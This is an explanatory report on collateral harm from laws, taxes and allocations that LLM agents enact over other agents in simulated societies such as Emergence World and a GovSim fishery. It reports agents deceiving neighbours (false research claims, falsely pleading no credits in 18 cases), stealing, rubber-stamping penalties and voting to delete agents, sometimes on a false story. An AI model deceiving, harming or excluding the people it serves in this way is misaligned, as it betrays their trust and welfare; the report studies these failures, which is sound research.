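# Collateral harm from policies that AI agents enact while governing other agents

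## What it means for an AI agent to govern others, and what counts as collateral harm

In research on AI agents that govern one another, collateral harm is damage that a policy does to some of the agents living under it when that damage is not the policy's stated purpose. Since 2025, several groups have built simulated societies in which some language models write laws, set taxes or assign work, and others prosper, starve or lose their place in the group as a result. Real institutions may soon delegate similar decisions. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points to hiring, education and healthcare as fields where language models are moving from giving advice towards making decisions.

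### Agents that govern

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. On each turn, a program shows the model its surroundings and some of its memories, the model writes what to do next, and the program carries out the action and stores the result. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set out an influential version with three parts. A memory stream records everything the agent has experienced in plain language, reflection condenses those records into general conclusions, and planning turns the conclusions into a schedule for the day. Later designs are more complex. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent more than 120 tools and three separate memories: a log of events, a diary, and a file on its relations with every other agent. Park and colleagues warn in a footnote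 that describing an agent as going somewhere or doing something is shorthand and implies no human-like agency. The same caution applies to verbs such as "decide" and "foresee".

A governing agent is an LLM agent whose decisions bind other agents. Its policies are the standing rules or allocations it sets for several agents. A theft or a punch is not a policy, however much it harms the victim.

Governing agents come in three roles. A legislator writes general rules, usually alongside others who vote on them. A planner sets taxes or budgets, which change what everyone gains from working without ordering anyone to do anything. An allocator decides who gets what, one case at a time. These roles differ in how easily their harm can be spotted. Anyone can read a law before it takes effect and look for harmful clauses. A tax does much of its damage through the reactions of the taxed, who may work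 less or shift their income, so its harm is harder to predict from its text. An allocator may have no written policy to read, and each of its choices can look sensible alone, so a pattern such as one recipient never getting any work shows up only in the record of many choices.

The damage takes two main forms. A lethal effect permanently ends an agent's participation, because the agent ran out of resources or because other agents deleted it. An exclusionary effect deprives some agents of membership, work, income or services that others keep. Exclusion can lead to a lethal effect, since an agent that loses its income may later run out of resources.

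### Four routes to harm

Imagine a village of twenty agents who share a granary and die without a daily ration.

Harm can be the purpose of a policy. For example, a council might pass a law to rid the village of newcomers, forcing every agent who arrived after spring to leave.

The agents who make a policy can foresee its harm and accept it. For example, a council halves the ration to make the grain last the winter, and two agents without savings starve, as one member had written in the debate that they would.

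Policymakers can fail to foresee collateral harm. To stop agents from claiming grain twice, the council requires every agent to collect its grain in person at noon. Nobody in the debate had thought of the three night watchmen, who sleep through noon and go hungry.

Agents can also die of neglect when nobody makes a policy. For example, grain might run low while two proposals go without a single vote. Something similar happened in one of the towns that Akkil and colleagues ran, where all ten agents died without ever casting a vote.

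The halved ration and the noon rule both do collateral harm. Whether the makers foresaw the harm affects how much blame they deserve and what a test of their competence should look for, but it does not determine whether the harm is collateral. The newcomers' expulsion is not collateral, because it is the law's purpose. The deaths in the village that never voted are not collateral either, because there was no policy to cause them as a side effect. Whether such deaths are any less serious has long been disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. The two can be kept apart without settling that dispute, because they call for different remedies. Better drafting can help a council that writes bad laws, but not one that never votes.

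It is hard to establish whether a language model foresaw a harm. The usual evidence is what the agent wrote, such as debate messages, private notes, or the reason it gave for its vote. If an agent named the victims before the law passed, it could at least see the harm. But a model can write a reason that played no part in its choice, and it may foresee a harm without mentioning it.

Ethicists have long distinguished between aiming at a harm and accepting it, under the doctrine of double effect. In the standard example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. On the traditional view, only the second can be permissible, because those deaths are a side effect and not the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stresses that calling a harm a side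 effect is not enough to justify it. The good must also be proportionate to the harm, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the agent must keep the harm small and look for less harmful alternatives. A council that halves the ration without asking whether the richer households could give up some grain fails that last requirement, even if it regrets the deaths.

Real laws are harder to judge because they have several clauses. Consider a "winter grain law" for the same village. One clause cuts the ration to the minimum an agent needs when the store falls below a quarter. Another moves the savings into a reserve, and the last ends the membership of any agent who cannot live on the new ration. That expulsion could be a side effect of saving grain or one of the ways the law saves it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the encyclopedia reports no clear resolution. It also cites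 experiments by Joshua Knobe which suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so a reader's sense of what the council meant is not neutral evidence. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, prints a similar law, which agents enacted for a fishery while its expulsion clause was still dormant.

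A law's stated purpose is a workable basis for deciding which of its harms are collateral. The winter grain law exists to conserve grain, so the expulsions under its last clause count as collateral, even though a strict reader of double effect might call them an intended means. Under this convention, a council can disguise a purge by giving the law a benign title. Two checks help. If a law only expels agents, expulsion is its purpose, whatever the title. If a law has several clauses, each clause needs a separate account of whom it harms, because the ration cut and the expulsion may affect different agents at different times.

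### The same world without the policy

A death counts against a policy only by comparison with the same world without it. Write $u_i$ for how well agent $i$ fares. The harm that a policy does to that agent is then

$$h_i = u_i(\text{without the policy}) - u_i(\text{with the policy}),$$

and a negative value means that the policy helped. Suppose Ana and Ben starve if the council leaves the ration alone, while Ana and Cleo starve if it cuts the ration. Two agents die either way, and a comparison of death tolls finds nothing. Yet the law saved Ben at Cleo's expense, and Ana's death, which happened under the law, does not count against it at all. Because collateral harm falls on some and not others, totals can hide it completely.

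Researchers can test a policy's effects in a simulation by running two copies of the world from the same starting point, one with the policy and one without. They give both copies the same seed, the number that determines the simulation's random choices. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) included a world with no taxes in its tests of tax systems, and Rehm used matching seeds to compare fisheries where agents could make laws with fisheries that had none. The two runs never match perfectly, because once a law changes one action, the conversations that follow change too, and some commercial models do not use the seed when they generate text. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence about the cause of any one death. Many pairs can show that a policy raises or lowers the rate of starvation, but they cannot reliably identify which agents starved because of it. A study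 with no lawless runs can report who died and under which law, but it cannot show that the law caused the deaths.

Comparing what happened under a policy with what would have happened without it can miss harm, even if the comparison uses a perfect copy of the world. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees would have died without the bombing too, so by this comparison it would seem to have harmed no one. The same error can occur in simulated societies. If a law expels an agent on day five that would otherwise have starved on day six, the agent is gone by the end of the run with or without the law, so comparing final counts doesn't reveal the harm.

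Beckers and colleagues adopt a definition that corrects the test by allowing some facts to be held as they actually were. In the actual world, the rebels killed no one in the camp. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing is a cause of their deaths. Records of a simulated society should therefore include when and how each agent left, not only how many remained.

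*Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm as causing an outcome worse than a default, so causing a death is not enough to count as harm, and people can disagree about the default. In the paper's example, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob. This harms Bob only if she was obliged to give them to him, because the default is then a world in which she did. Whether a council's laws cause harm also depends on the default. A clumsy ration rule may appear to save lives compared with having no law at all, but to kill people needlessly compared with the rule that the council debated and rejected. The no-policy world is the simplest default, and often the only one that an experiment includes, but it sets a low bar. It also leaves out deaths from neglect, because a village that never voted is itself the no-policy world. Those deaths count against the council only if the default is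 a council that does its job.

### Adding up the outcomes

A comparison agent by agent produces a long list of gains and losses, and a planner needs some way of ranking one list against another. The most common summary of inequality is the Gini coefficient. For $n$ agents with holdings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}.$$

The numerator adds up the wealth gaps between all pairs of agents, and the denominator scales the result by total wealth. If all agents hold the same amount, $G$ is 0. If one agent holds everything, $G$ is $(n-1)/n$, which is close to 1 only in a large group.

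A low Gini coefficient means little unless one knows which agents have dropped out of the calculation. Suppose four agents hold 4, 40, 40 and 40 coins, which gives a fairly equal coefficient of 0.22. If an agent needs 5 coins to survive, the poorest one dies, and a coefficient that covers only the survivors falls to 0, perfect equality. Akkil and colleagues compute their coefficient over survivors only, so it could fall in the same way.

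A social welfare function is a rule for adding up individual outcomes into one score, so that a planner has something to maximise. The utilitarian version takes the sum of everyone's well-being. The version associated with the philosopher John Rawls looks only at the worst-off. Zheng and colleagues list both, but their planner mainly maximises a product,

$$\text{welfare} = \left(1 - G\,\frac{n}{n-1}\right) \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,$$

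in which the first factor measures equality and the second is total wealth. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, instead divide each worker's well-being by that worker's pre-tax income before adding up, so that low earners weigh more.

The choice of objective can decide who lives. If each of the four agents above instead held 20 coins, and each coin stood for one unit of well-being, the sum would be 80, compared with 124 in the unequal village. The product would also be lower, at 80 compared with 88, although it was supposed to protect equality. Only the rule that scores a village by its worst-off member ranks the equal village, where nobody starves, higher. A planner that maximises either of the other two scores would choose the village with starvation without malice or arithmetic error, because the harm comes from the objective, which a human usually wrote.

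### From tax planners to voting towns

The first planners of this kind learned by trial and error and were not language models. In a 2020 study by Zheng and colleagues, four workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses, while a planner set the income tax ten times per run and divided the revenue equally. The workers and the planner were all neural networks with no prior knowledge of economics. The learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over a leading formula from tax theory, even though the workers found ways to game them. A follow-up, *The AI Economist* (2021), recovered the theoretically optimal tax in simple economies. Workers in both studies had no way to write to the planner or vote it out.

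Language models let simulated agents talk to each other. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 agents that kept daily routines, gossiped, and spread word of a Valentine's Day party that a user had suggested to only one of them. Later simulations grew quickly, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers societies of up to a million agents. The early towns had customs but no binding law, so an agent could ignore the party.

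In more recent experiments, governing decisions have consequences. Akkil and colleagues built a town where agents could vote to move credits and delete agents. In Rehm's study, five agents govern a fishery through laws written as code, and in the hardest setting the lake cannot feed them all. The study then replays one such law to examine what the voters knew about its harm. Shi and colleagues have one model assign tasks to twelve weaker ones and measure how unevenly the work is distributed. Karten and colleagues have a language model set tax brackets for up to a hundred simulated workers. In other experiments, models divide social budgets and write labour law.

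## A simulated town whose votes could move credits and delete agents

Akkil and colleagues at the American start-up Emergence AI ran five copies of their simulated town, Emergence World, for 15 days each in the spring of 2026, with ten agents per copy. Twenty-seven of the 50 agents died. Votes seem to have had little to do with the deaths, although several news outlets covered the result as a test of how AI governs. The best evidence that a law did harm comes from a copy in which no agents died.

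### Energy, credits and votes

Each agent's energy falls constantly, and to restore it the agent has to go home and pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Everyone starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch, and their peers vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits, or steal up to ten at a time. The project's documentation, also by Akkil and colleagues, lists running out of energy and losing a governance vote as the only ways to die, so punches and fires cannot kill an agent.

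The company has not released the software that ran the town. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built their own version from the published prompts and activity logs. They ran the time-based rules five times faster, and a full store of energy lasted six hours, which implies about thirty hours in the original. If one credit bought a full recharge, an agent that never earned anything would have run out of energy after about five days.

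Any agent could propose a law at the town hall. A proposal passed once 70 per cent of all agents supported it. The proposer's support counted automatically, so in a full town six more votes were enough to pass a proposal and four votes against were enough to block it. A separate language model, the Town Hall Administrator, then carried out the decision. It could amend the constitution, add a tool, create or delete an agent, or change the settings of the simulation.

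Nothing enforced the laws beyond that. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that reports had no effect. A law could therefore hurt an agent only if the administrator changed something in the world or other agents chose to act on it.

### Five towns with the same rules

Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth town mixed all four. All five towns had the same roles, starting credits, tools and rules. The crime counts below come from the company's announcement of the results, which Akkil and colleagues also wrote. Most of the other figures come from their paper.

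| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate volume, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, around 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |

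Every agent survived in the town with the most crime, while a town with almost no crime died out entirely. The two towns that died out were the only two that added nothing to their constitutions. If laws had caused most of the deaths, one would expect the deaths to be concentrated in the towns that did add to theirs.

### A tax on inaction

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first simulated day. An agent called Flora proposed one of them, titled "Inaction Tax: Redistributing Credits from Stagnant Agents". It got six votes and is recorded as implemented.

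Much of the idea for the tax came from the experimenters. Flora's human-written role description includes an instruction to push for taxes, bounties and penalties, and the agent's ultimate goal is an economy where "doing nothing is expensive". Stagnation was also already a breach of the social contract under the constitution that every town started with. The tax is therefore weak evidence about whether language models would invent such a rule unprompted. It is better evidence of how the other agents responded to a penalty that one of them had been instructed to propose. Enough of them approved it within a day.

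It is much harder to say whom the tax harmed. Its stated purpose was to take credits from idle agents, so their loss was intended. Collateral harm would be, for example, an agent that could no longer afford to recharge, or one that was taxed although it worked hard at something the tax did not count. Akkil and colleagues report the tax's title, the vote and the outcome, but not the rate, the definition of stagnation or any payments. They also caution that a count of new articles does not show whether anyone complied with them. All ten agents were alive at the end, so the tax killed nobody. Whether it caused other collateral harm is unknown, and the voters could hardly have predicted who would suffer it, because everyone had started that day with three credits and no agent yet had a record of idleness.

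The "Falsifiability Standard", another law from the first day, has a better-documented side effect. It required public research claims to be testable. Agents later coordinated two experiments that involved publishing claims they knew were false, to measure how the rest of the town would respond. An agent called Anvil messaged another agent, telling it to put the false claim on a blog or the public billboard. Akkil and colleagues describe this as deception that the town's falsifiability articles rewarded.

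A law meant to make public statements more reliable thus gave agents a reason to mislead their neighbours. This fits the definition of collateral harm, although the damage seems to have been slight. The causal link is tentative because the town never ran without the law, and its agents also lied for other reasons. In 18 verified cases, an agent pleaded that it had no credits and would shut down when, according to the ledger, it had credits to spend.

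### A deletion, and an arrival that never happened

The company's announcement reports one deletion by vote. An agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after what Akkil and colleagues call a breakdown in governance and relationships. In its diary, Mira described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The announcement does not identify the town. If the episode belongs to the reported runs, it happened in the Grok town or the mixed one, because the Claude and Gemini towns lost no agents and the GPT-5-mini town held no votes.

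Mira's death is the only one that Akkil and colleagues trace to a vote. The proposal was meant to remove Mira, so the death was not collateral harm. The experimenters themselves had written the standing rule that allowed 70 per cent of the vote to delete any agent.

Mira's consent makes the case unusual, but it does not settle how to judge the other voters, who had already supplied the rest of the 70 per cent. They may have voted for the removal because Mira wanted it, or they may have been willing to delete an agent that wanted to stay. The published record fits both explanations, since neither the announcement nor the paper includes the voters' reasons or the text of the proposal.

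The mixed town also tried to add members. After earlier drafts failed or lapsed, its survivors passed a proposal to create Lux, a new member who would serve as "metabolic auditor". The administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. The survivors still spent several days preparing for Lux. They adopted a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's founding history, and two of them published a letter to the newcomer.

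No agent is known to have died because of the wasted days. The episode matters more for interpreting the rest of the record, because the town's system listed the law as implemented even though it changed nothing. The only evidence that the Claude town's inaction tax ever took effect is that it was also listed as implemented.

### What killed the agents

Each model played ordinary residents, who could make laws or stay away from the town hall, and no model ruled any of these towns. Most press coverage simplified this and described the models as rulers. Fortune (2026) described five simulations, each "governed by a different AI". In IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*, Grok "oversaw" the total collapse of a society. heise online's *Research simulation* presented the experiment as a preview of how different models would rule the world. Euronews (2026) did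 report that agents could die from lost energy or by a council vote.

The GPT-5-mini town is the clearest counterexample, because its agents put forward proposals but never voted on any of them. heise online appears to credit this town with two laws, but no proposal could have passed without votes. The agents died because, according to the company's announcement, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive.

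Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that the deaths in all the original towns appeared to come from lost energy, not crime. Agents kept working but stopped recharging, and some died while they still had credits. The conclusion held even in the Grok town, where the first punches came within hours of the start. Little more than an hour after those punches, Flora threatened the agent Anchor with a remark about tax evaders and then stole Anchor's credits, although the town never wrote a tax into its constitution.

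In their own experiments, too, survival depended heavily on a technical setting that no resident had voted on. They populated their version of the town with a newer Grok model and, in some runs, had the software block every attempted crime. In one of those crime-free runs, seven of the ten agents still died because they ran out of energy. They then changed the economy and added low-energy warnings and an automatic recharge for any agent that reached zero energy with credits left. After that, the crime-free town stayed stable in all five runs.

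Crime may still have hastened some deaths in the original towns. Theft takes the credits that pay for energy, and a fire closes a building for four hours, which keeps an agent from recharging there if the building is its home. But theft doesn't explain the death of an agent that still had unspent credits. A better government might not have saved that agent, because taxes and grants don't help an agent that doesn't use the credits it has.

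This evidence has gaps. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a different Grok model and a smaller, faster town. They were also testing a rule-enforcement system they had designed, though this gave them no obvious reason to favour energy over crime as the cause of death. Akkil and colleagues do not give a cause for each of the seven deaths in the mixed town, so a law could have contributed to some of them.

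### Near-unanimous approval as a warning sign

Akkil and colleagues regard 55 to 85 per cent approval as a healthy range and anything higher as a sign that voters are approving proposals without scrutiny. The Claude town's 98 per cent is well above that range, and the company's announcement describes a "rubber-stamp dynamic". Their paper is milder, noting that the large number of votes suggests active engagement. The agents' prompt did instruct them to weigh pros and cons and not to vote for everything.

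The voting procedure might have hidden some dissent. A proposal passed automatically with its sixth vote, so an opponent who arrived late left no trace. The Claude town's average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits that pattern. But this can't explain much. Suppose that three of the nine other agents opposed a typical law and that all nine voted in random order. Each opponent would then have had a six-in-seven chance of voting before the sixth supporter, and the record would show an average of

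$$3 \times \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 2.6$$

votes against each law. It actually shows about seven votes against in the whole 15 days, or one for every eight proposals. If there was much opposition, it stayed away from the town hall.

Approval rates do not track deaths in these five towns. The Claude town did agree on nearly everything and lose no agents, while the mixed town disagreed the most and lost seven, but this contrast is weak evidence because the towns also ran on different models.

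High approval is more troubling when a law carries a penalty, because applying the law makes some agent worse off. When almost everyone votes for such a law, the agents it penalizes either accepted the loss, did not foresee it, or did not vote. The inaction tax needed only six votes to pass, so three agents could have ended up paying most of it without having voted.

Ten agents running on one model may also not provide much independent judgement. If seven voters each had an independent, even chance of overlooking a harmful clause, all seven would overlook it only once in 128 cases. If they overlook it because of something in their shared training, all seven may do so nearly half the time. The agents' different roles and memories should make their errors less correlated, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents built on the same model made correlated choices,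 so when one made a poor decision, many others tended to make it too.

Some proposals may also have won high approval because objections were resolved before the vote, since agents in the town could comment on a proposal and its author could revise it. A high approval rate is therefore a reason to check whether anyone in the debate mentioned who would lose out, but it does not establish that the law was harmful or that the voters were careless. Establishing that would take a controlled vote on a law with known victims, like the one Rehm later staged.

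### One reported run per town, and a second season

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad pattern, but they report only one run of each. A single run can mislead. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their town three times with identical rules and no enforcement, between two and seven agents survived and the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The announcement lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper lists 237 explicit violations, and the paper attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

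The team chose the models for their low cost, and the models' developers have since moved on to newer ones. Agents running on a stronger model might recharge in time, which would prevent many of the deaths even if their laws were no better.

Every town had a town hall, and no run removed lawmaking while keeping everything else the same. This is the biggest gap for studying collateral harm, because comparisons between the towns mostly reflect differences between models. The inequality figures also cover only surviving agents.

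Emergence AI has since run the experiment again. Akkil and colleagues had planned a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, and it was under way by July, when JDN interviewed the company's chief executive in *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). The results reached the press later in the year, including in a Bloomberg report that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 relayed in *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*. This time, seven identical towns ran for 16 days, and the researchers disturbed them with phishing attacks and false information.

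In one staged scenario, agents accepted a false story from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number. As with Mira, the death was the purpose of the vote. But these voters were wrong about the facts, and someone needed to check the story before the vote. A better forecast of the vote's effects could not have corrected the mistake. The second season introduced new shocks along with new models, so it is unclear from that season whether the newer models would have written better laws in the original town.

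## A fishery that cannot feed everyone, governed by laws written as code

Rehm, a researcher at Meta, compared communities with laws to communities without them, which Emergence World did not do, in a simulated fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern. In its harshest version, the lake can feed only four of the five agents, so they must find food elsewhere, choose who goes hungry, or let someone go hungry without choosing who.

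### The lake before it had laws

The fishery is an extension of GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, the program reveals all the catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below five tons. A run counts as a survival if the fishery lasts twelve months.

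Most models failed this test in 2024. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 53 per cent of runs, averaged over the fishery and two equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. Many smaller models used up the resource in the first month. Agents who could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those who could. Survival was four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Piatti and colleagues presented that sentence as a form of moral reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everybody acted as it does. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that most of the benefit came from the number in the sentence.

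The 2024 scores are out of date. Silverio et al. got a sustainable fishery from a small open model with 14 billion parameters, and *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) ran a similar game with four equal agents on newer models, and GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B sustained the resource in every run.

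In GovSim, agents could agree on a catch limit and then ignore it, and an agent that caught nothing kept playing. The game could therefore show a group ruining its lake, but not a policy that fed some members at the expense of others. Rehm added a minimum ration and the power to pass binding laws.

### One round of lawmaking

A run lasts up to twelve rounds, and the agents fish at the start of each one. Every agent needs seven units to survive a round. If its catch falls short, the program takes the difference from its savings. An agent whose savings cannot cover the shortfall starves and is permanently removed from the run.

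The agents then discuss the state of the lake, and each may propose a law by writing a short Python function. A law can set catch limits and penalties, move resources between agents' accounts and a common treasury, or end an agent's membership (a removal law).

Before anyone votes, a checking program runs the law on a copy of the world. It rejects laws that create resources out of nothing, overdraw the treasury or set a catch limit too low to live on. The law's author gets the error message and up to two chances to fix the code. The checker allows laws that remove agents, as long as at least one agent remains.

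A law that passes the check goes on the ballot with a one-sentence summary and a preview listing the changes it made in the trial run. If the law expelled an agent called Kate in that run, the preview lists her by name as removed. Voters do not see the code. If a simple majority approves the law, the program executes it at the start of every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

Unlike residents of Emergence World, the agents cannot ignore these laws, because the code enforces them, including any law that excludes an agent. Agents can soften a badly drafted clause only if they notice it and legislate again. One model plays all five agents in a run and also writes the ballot summaries, so blind spots that the voters share could also distort the summaries they read.

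### The arithmetic of a lake of 56

Write $S_t$ for the stock of fish at the start of round $t$, $H_t$ for the total catch of all agents in that round, and $C_{t+1}$ for the lake's capacity in the next round. As long as the catch does not exceed the stock, the next round starts with

$$S_{t+1} = \min\{\,2(S_t - H_t),\ C_{t+1}\,\}.$$

The fish the agents leave in the lake double each round, up to the lake's capacity. If that capacity is constant and the lake starts full, the agents can take half the capacity every round without depleting the stock. Five agents need 7 units each, or 35 units a round.

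All runs start with a full lake of 100, and Rehm varies the lake's capacity after that. In the abundant version, the capacity stays at 100 and the lake yields 50 units a round, far more than the agents need. In the tight version, the capacity falls to 65 and the yield to 32.5, which is too little unless the agents save the early surplus. In the fatal version, the capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28, exactly enough for four agents.

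An obvious response to the fatal version is to share the yield equally. An agent could write that law as follows:

```python
def equal_shares(world):
    members = [a for a in world.agents if a.active]
    for a in members:
        a.catch_cap = (world.capacity / 2) / len(members)
    return world
```

With five members and a capacity of 56, the limit is 5.6 units each. This looks fair and would keep the lake full forever, but it leaves every agent 1.4 units short each round, and all five starve once their savings run out. If they all started with the same savings, they would starve in the same round, and the Gini coefficient of their catches would be zero throughout.

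The checker exists partly to stop such laws. It raises any limit that would leave an agent with less than seven units after savings and sends the proposal back to its author. This blocks one kind of collateral harm before the vote, but the shortage remains because, with every limit back at seven, five agents take 35 units from a lake that replaces only 28.

Removing one agent closes the gap, because the remaining four need only 28 units. A treasury of 100 also closes it, because it could cover the shortfall of seven units a round for fourteen rounds, longer than the game lasts. Paying each agent 1.4 units every round would raise it from the equal limit of 5.6 to the seven units it needs.

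Saving fish in the lake for the end would not be enough. If the capacity stood at 56 for all twelve rounds, the most the agents could ever catch, by taking 28 in each of eleven rounds and emptying the lake in the last, is

$$11 \times 28 + 56 = 364,$$

while five agents need 420 and four need 336. The live runs are a little kinder, because the capacity takes a few rounds to fall from 100 and the agents can save some of the early surplus. Even so, none of the 80 fatal runs without a stocked treasury or another change to the rules kept all five agents alive to the end.

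The longer a community waits to remove members, the more it has to remove to survive. Suppose five agents each take seven units from a full lake of 56. They leave 21, which grows to 42. After another round they leave 7, which grows to 14. A stock of 56 can support four agents, a stock of 42 three, and a stock of 14 only one, so the community has to remove one member if it acts at the start but four if it waits two rounds.

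### Survival with and without laws

Rehm ran each version 40 times with lawmaking and 40 times without, using eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral with five seeds each. The main measure is intact survival, meaning that the run reaches its last round and no agent has starved. The mean number of survivors counts agents alive at the end, with zero for any run in which the fishery collapsed early.

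| Lake | Government | Intact survival | Mean survivors (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundant | Majority vote | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Tight | No laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Tight | Majority vote | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Fatal | No laws | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Fatal | Majority vote with a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |
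| Fatal | Single ruler | 15.0% | 0.47 |

Laws seem to help when there is enough for everyone. In 12 of the 40 matched pairs of abundant runs, only the run with laws was intact, and in 3, only the run without laws was. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six such tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises p to .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

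Much of the gain came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Without laws, its communities emptied the abundant lake within about three rounds and none stayed intact, while four out of five stayed intact with laws. For Mistral Small 4, the number of intact runs fell from three without laws to one with them. Its laws may have done harm, but five runs per model are too few to tell.

Some agents starved even though the lake stayed healthy. In its five abundant runs without laws, Mistral Large 3 never overfished and the lake always lasted all twelve rounds, yet on average only 1.6 of the five agents were alive at the end. The others must have caught too little to live on, and neither scarcity nor any law can explain their deaths. When the same model could legislate, an average of 1.6 agents still survived, so its laws did not improve survival.

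In the fatal version, laws made almost no difference to how many agents survived. Average survival was 0.45 with and without them, and only one run out of 40 counted as intact.

### Reasoning, a treasury and a single ruler

Rehm then changed one thing at a time in the fatal version. With extended reasoning, the models could work through a problem at length before proposing laws or making decisions, and intact survival rose to 27.5 per cent, or eleven of 40 runs. Starting the treasury with 100 units also produced eleven successes. Chance would not easily explain either improvement (p = .006 and p = .002, before any correction for multiple tests).

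The percentages match, but the outcomes for the agents differed. All eleven reasoning successes removed members. Ten of the eleven treasury successes kept all five agents alive and in the community, and the other removed at least one.

The reasoning communities also removed more agents than they needed to. Across all 40 of these runs, 33 agents were alive at the end, spread over 15 runs. Eleven of those 15 communities were intact. The other four each had at least one survivor, so the intact communities kept at most 29 of their 55 original members. Nobody in the intact communities starved, so laws removed at least 26 agents. Removing one agent from each, eleven in total, could have been enough if it had happened while the lake was still full.

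Reasoning made voters more willing to pass laws of every kind. They approved 62 per cent of proposals, compared with 24 per cent in the ordinary fatal runs. The treasury instead changed what agents proposed. Agents could use it to pay for a neighbour's ration, so they had less reason to propose expelling the neighbour. Removal bills fell from 23 per cent of proposals to 6 per cent, and well over half of the proposals were welfare laws.

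But the agents had to pass a law to spend the treasury, and five of the eight models never kept a community intact with it. GPT-5.4 Nano produced no valid proposals in its five treasury runs, and its fisheries collapsed after three or four rounds on average, with the treasury's 100 units unspent. This neglect is worse than neglect in a village with nothing to hand out.

Other agents did legislate, but drafted the law badly. In one treasury run, Mistral Small 4 enacted a payment to poor agents without deducting the money from the treasury. The law passed its trial because no agent was poor enough to qualify that day. Whenever an agent did qualify, the checker would detect resources that had no source and cancel the payment, so the law could never pay anyone.

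A single ruler can enact any valid law without a vote, and the checker does not allow a law to remove the ruler. All 32 removal bills in these runs took effect. Even so, only six of the 40 communities survived intact, and the average number of survivors was 0.47, almost the same as under majority vote. The difference in intact survival could be due to chance (p = .062). All six intact communities came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

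These results don't establish that voting protects agents better than one-agent rule. Rulers passed an average of 3.3 laws per run, slightly fewer than voters in the ordinary runs and less than a third as many as voters with extended reasoning. Rehm notes that the comparison therefore mixes the effects of concentrated power and fewer laws, and that testing a ruler with extended reasoning would help separate them.

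### What intact survival leaves out

Rehm defines intact survival as

$$\text{ICS} = \mathbf{1}\left[\,m = T \;\wedge\; R = 0\,\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of rounds completed, $T$ is twelve and $R$ is the number of agents that starved. The score is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Removals do not appear in it. If one agent starves and four live, the community scores 0. If a law expels four agents and one lives, it scores 1.

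Rehm acknowledges that the measure represents survival without uncontrolled starvation, not a complete community. There is some reason to distinguish removal from starvation. The group decides to remove an agent, often with time to debate it, while starvation may simply happen to the group. The live game also does not specify what happens to agents after removal, so a removed agent might have found other work.

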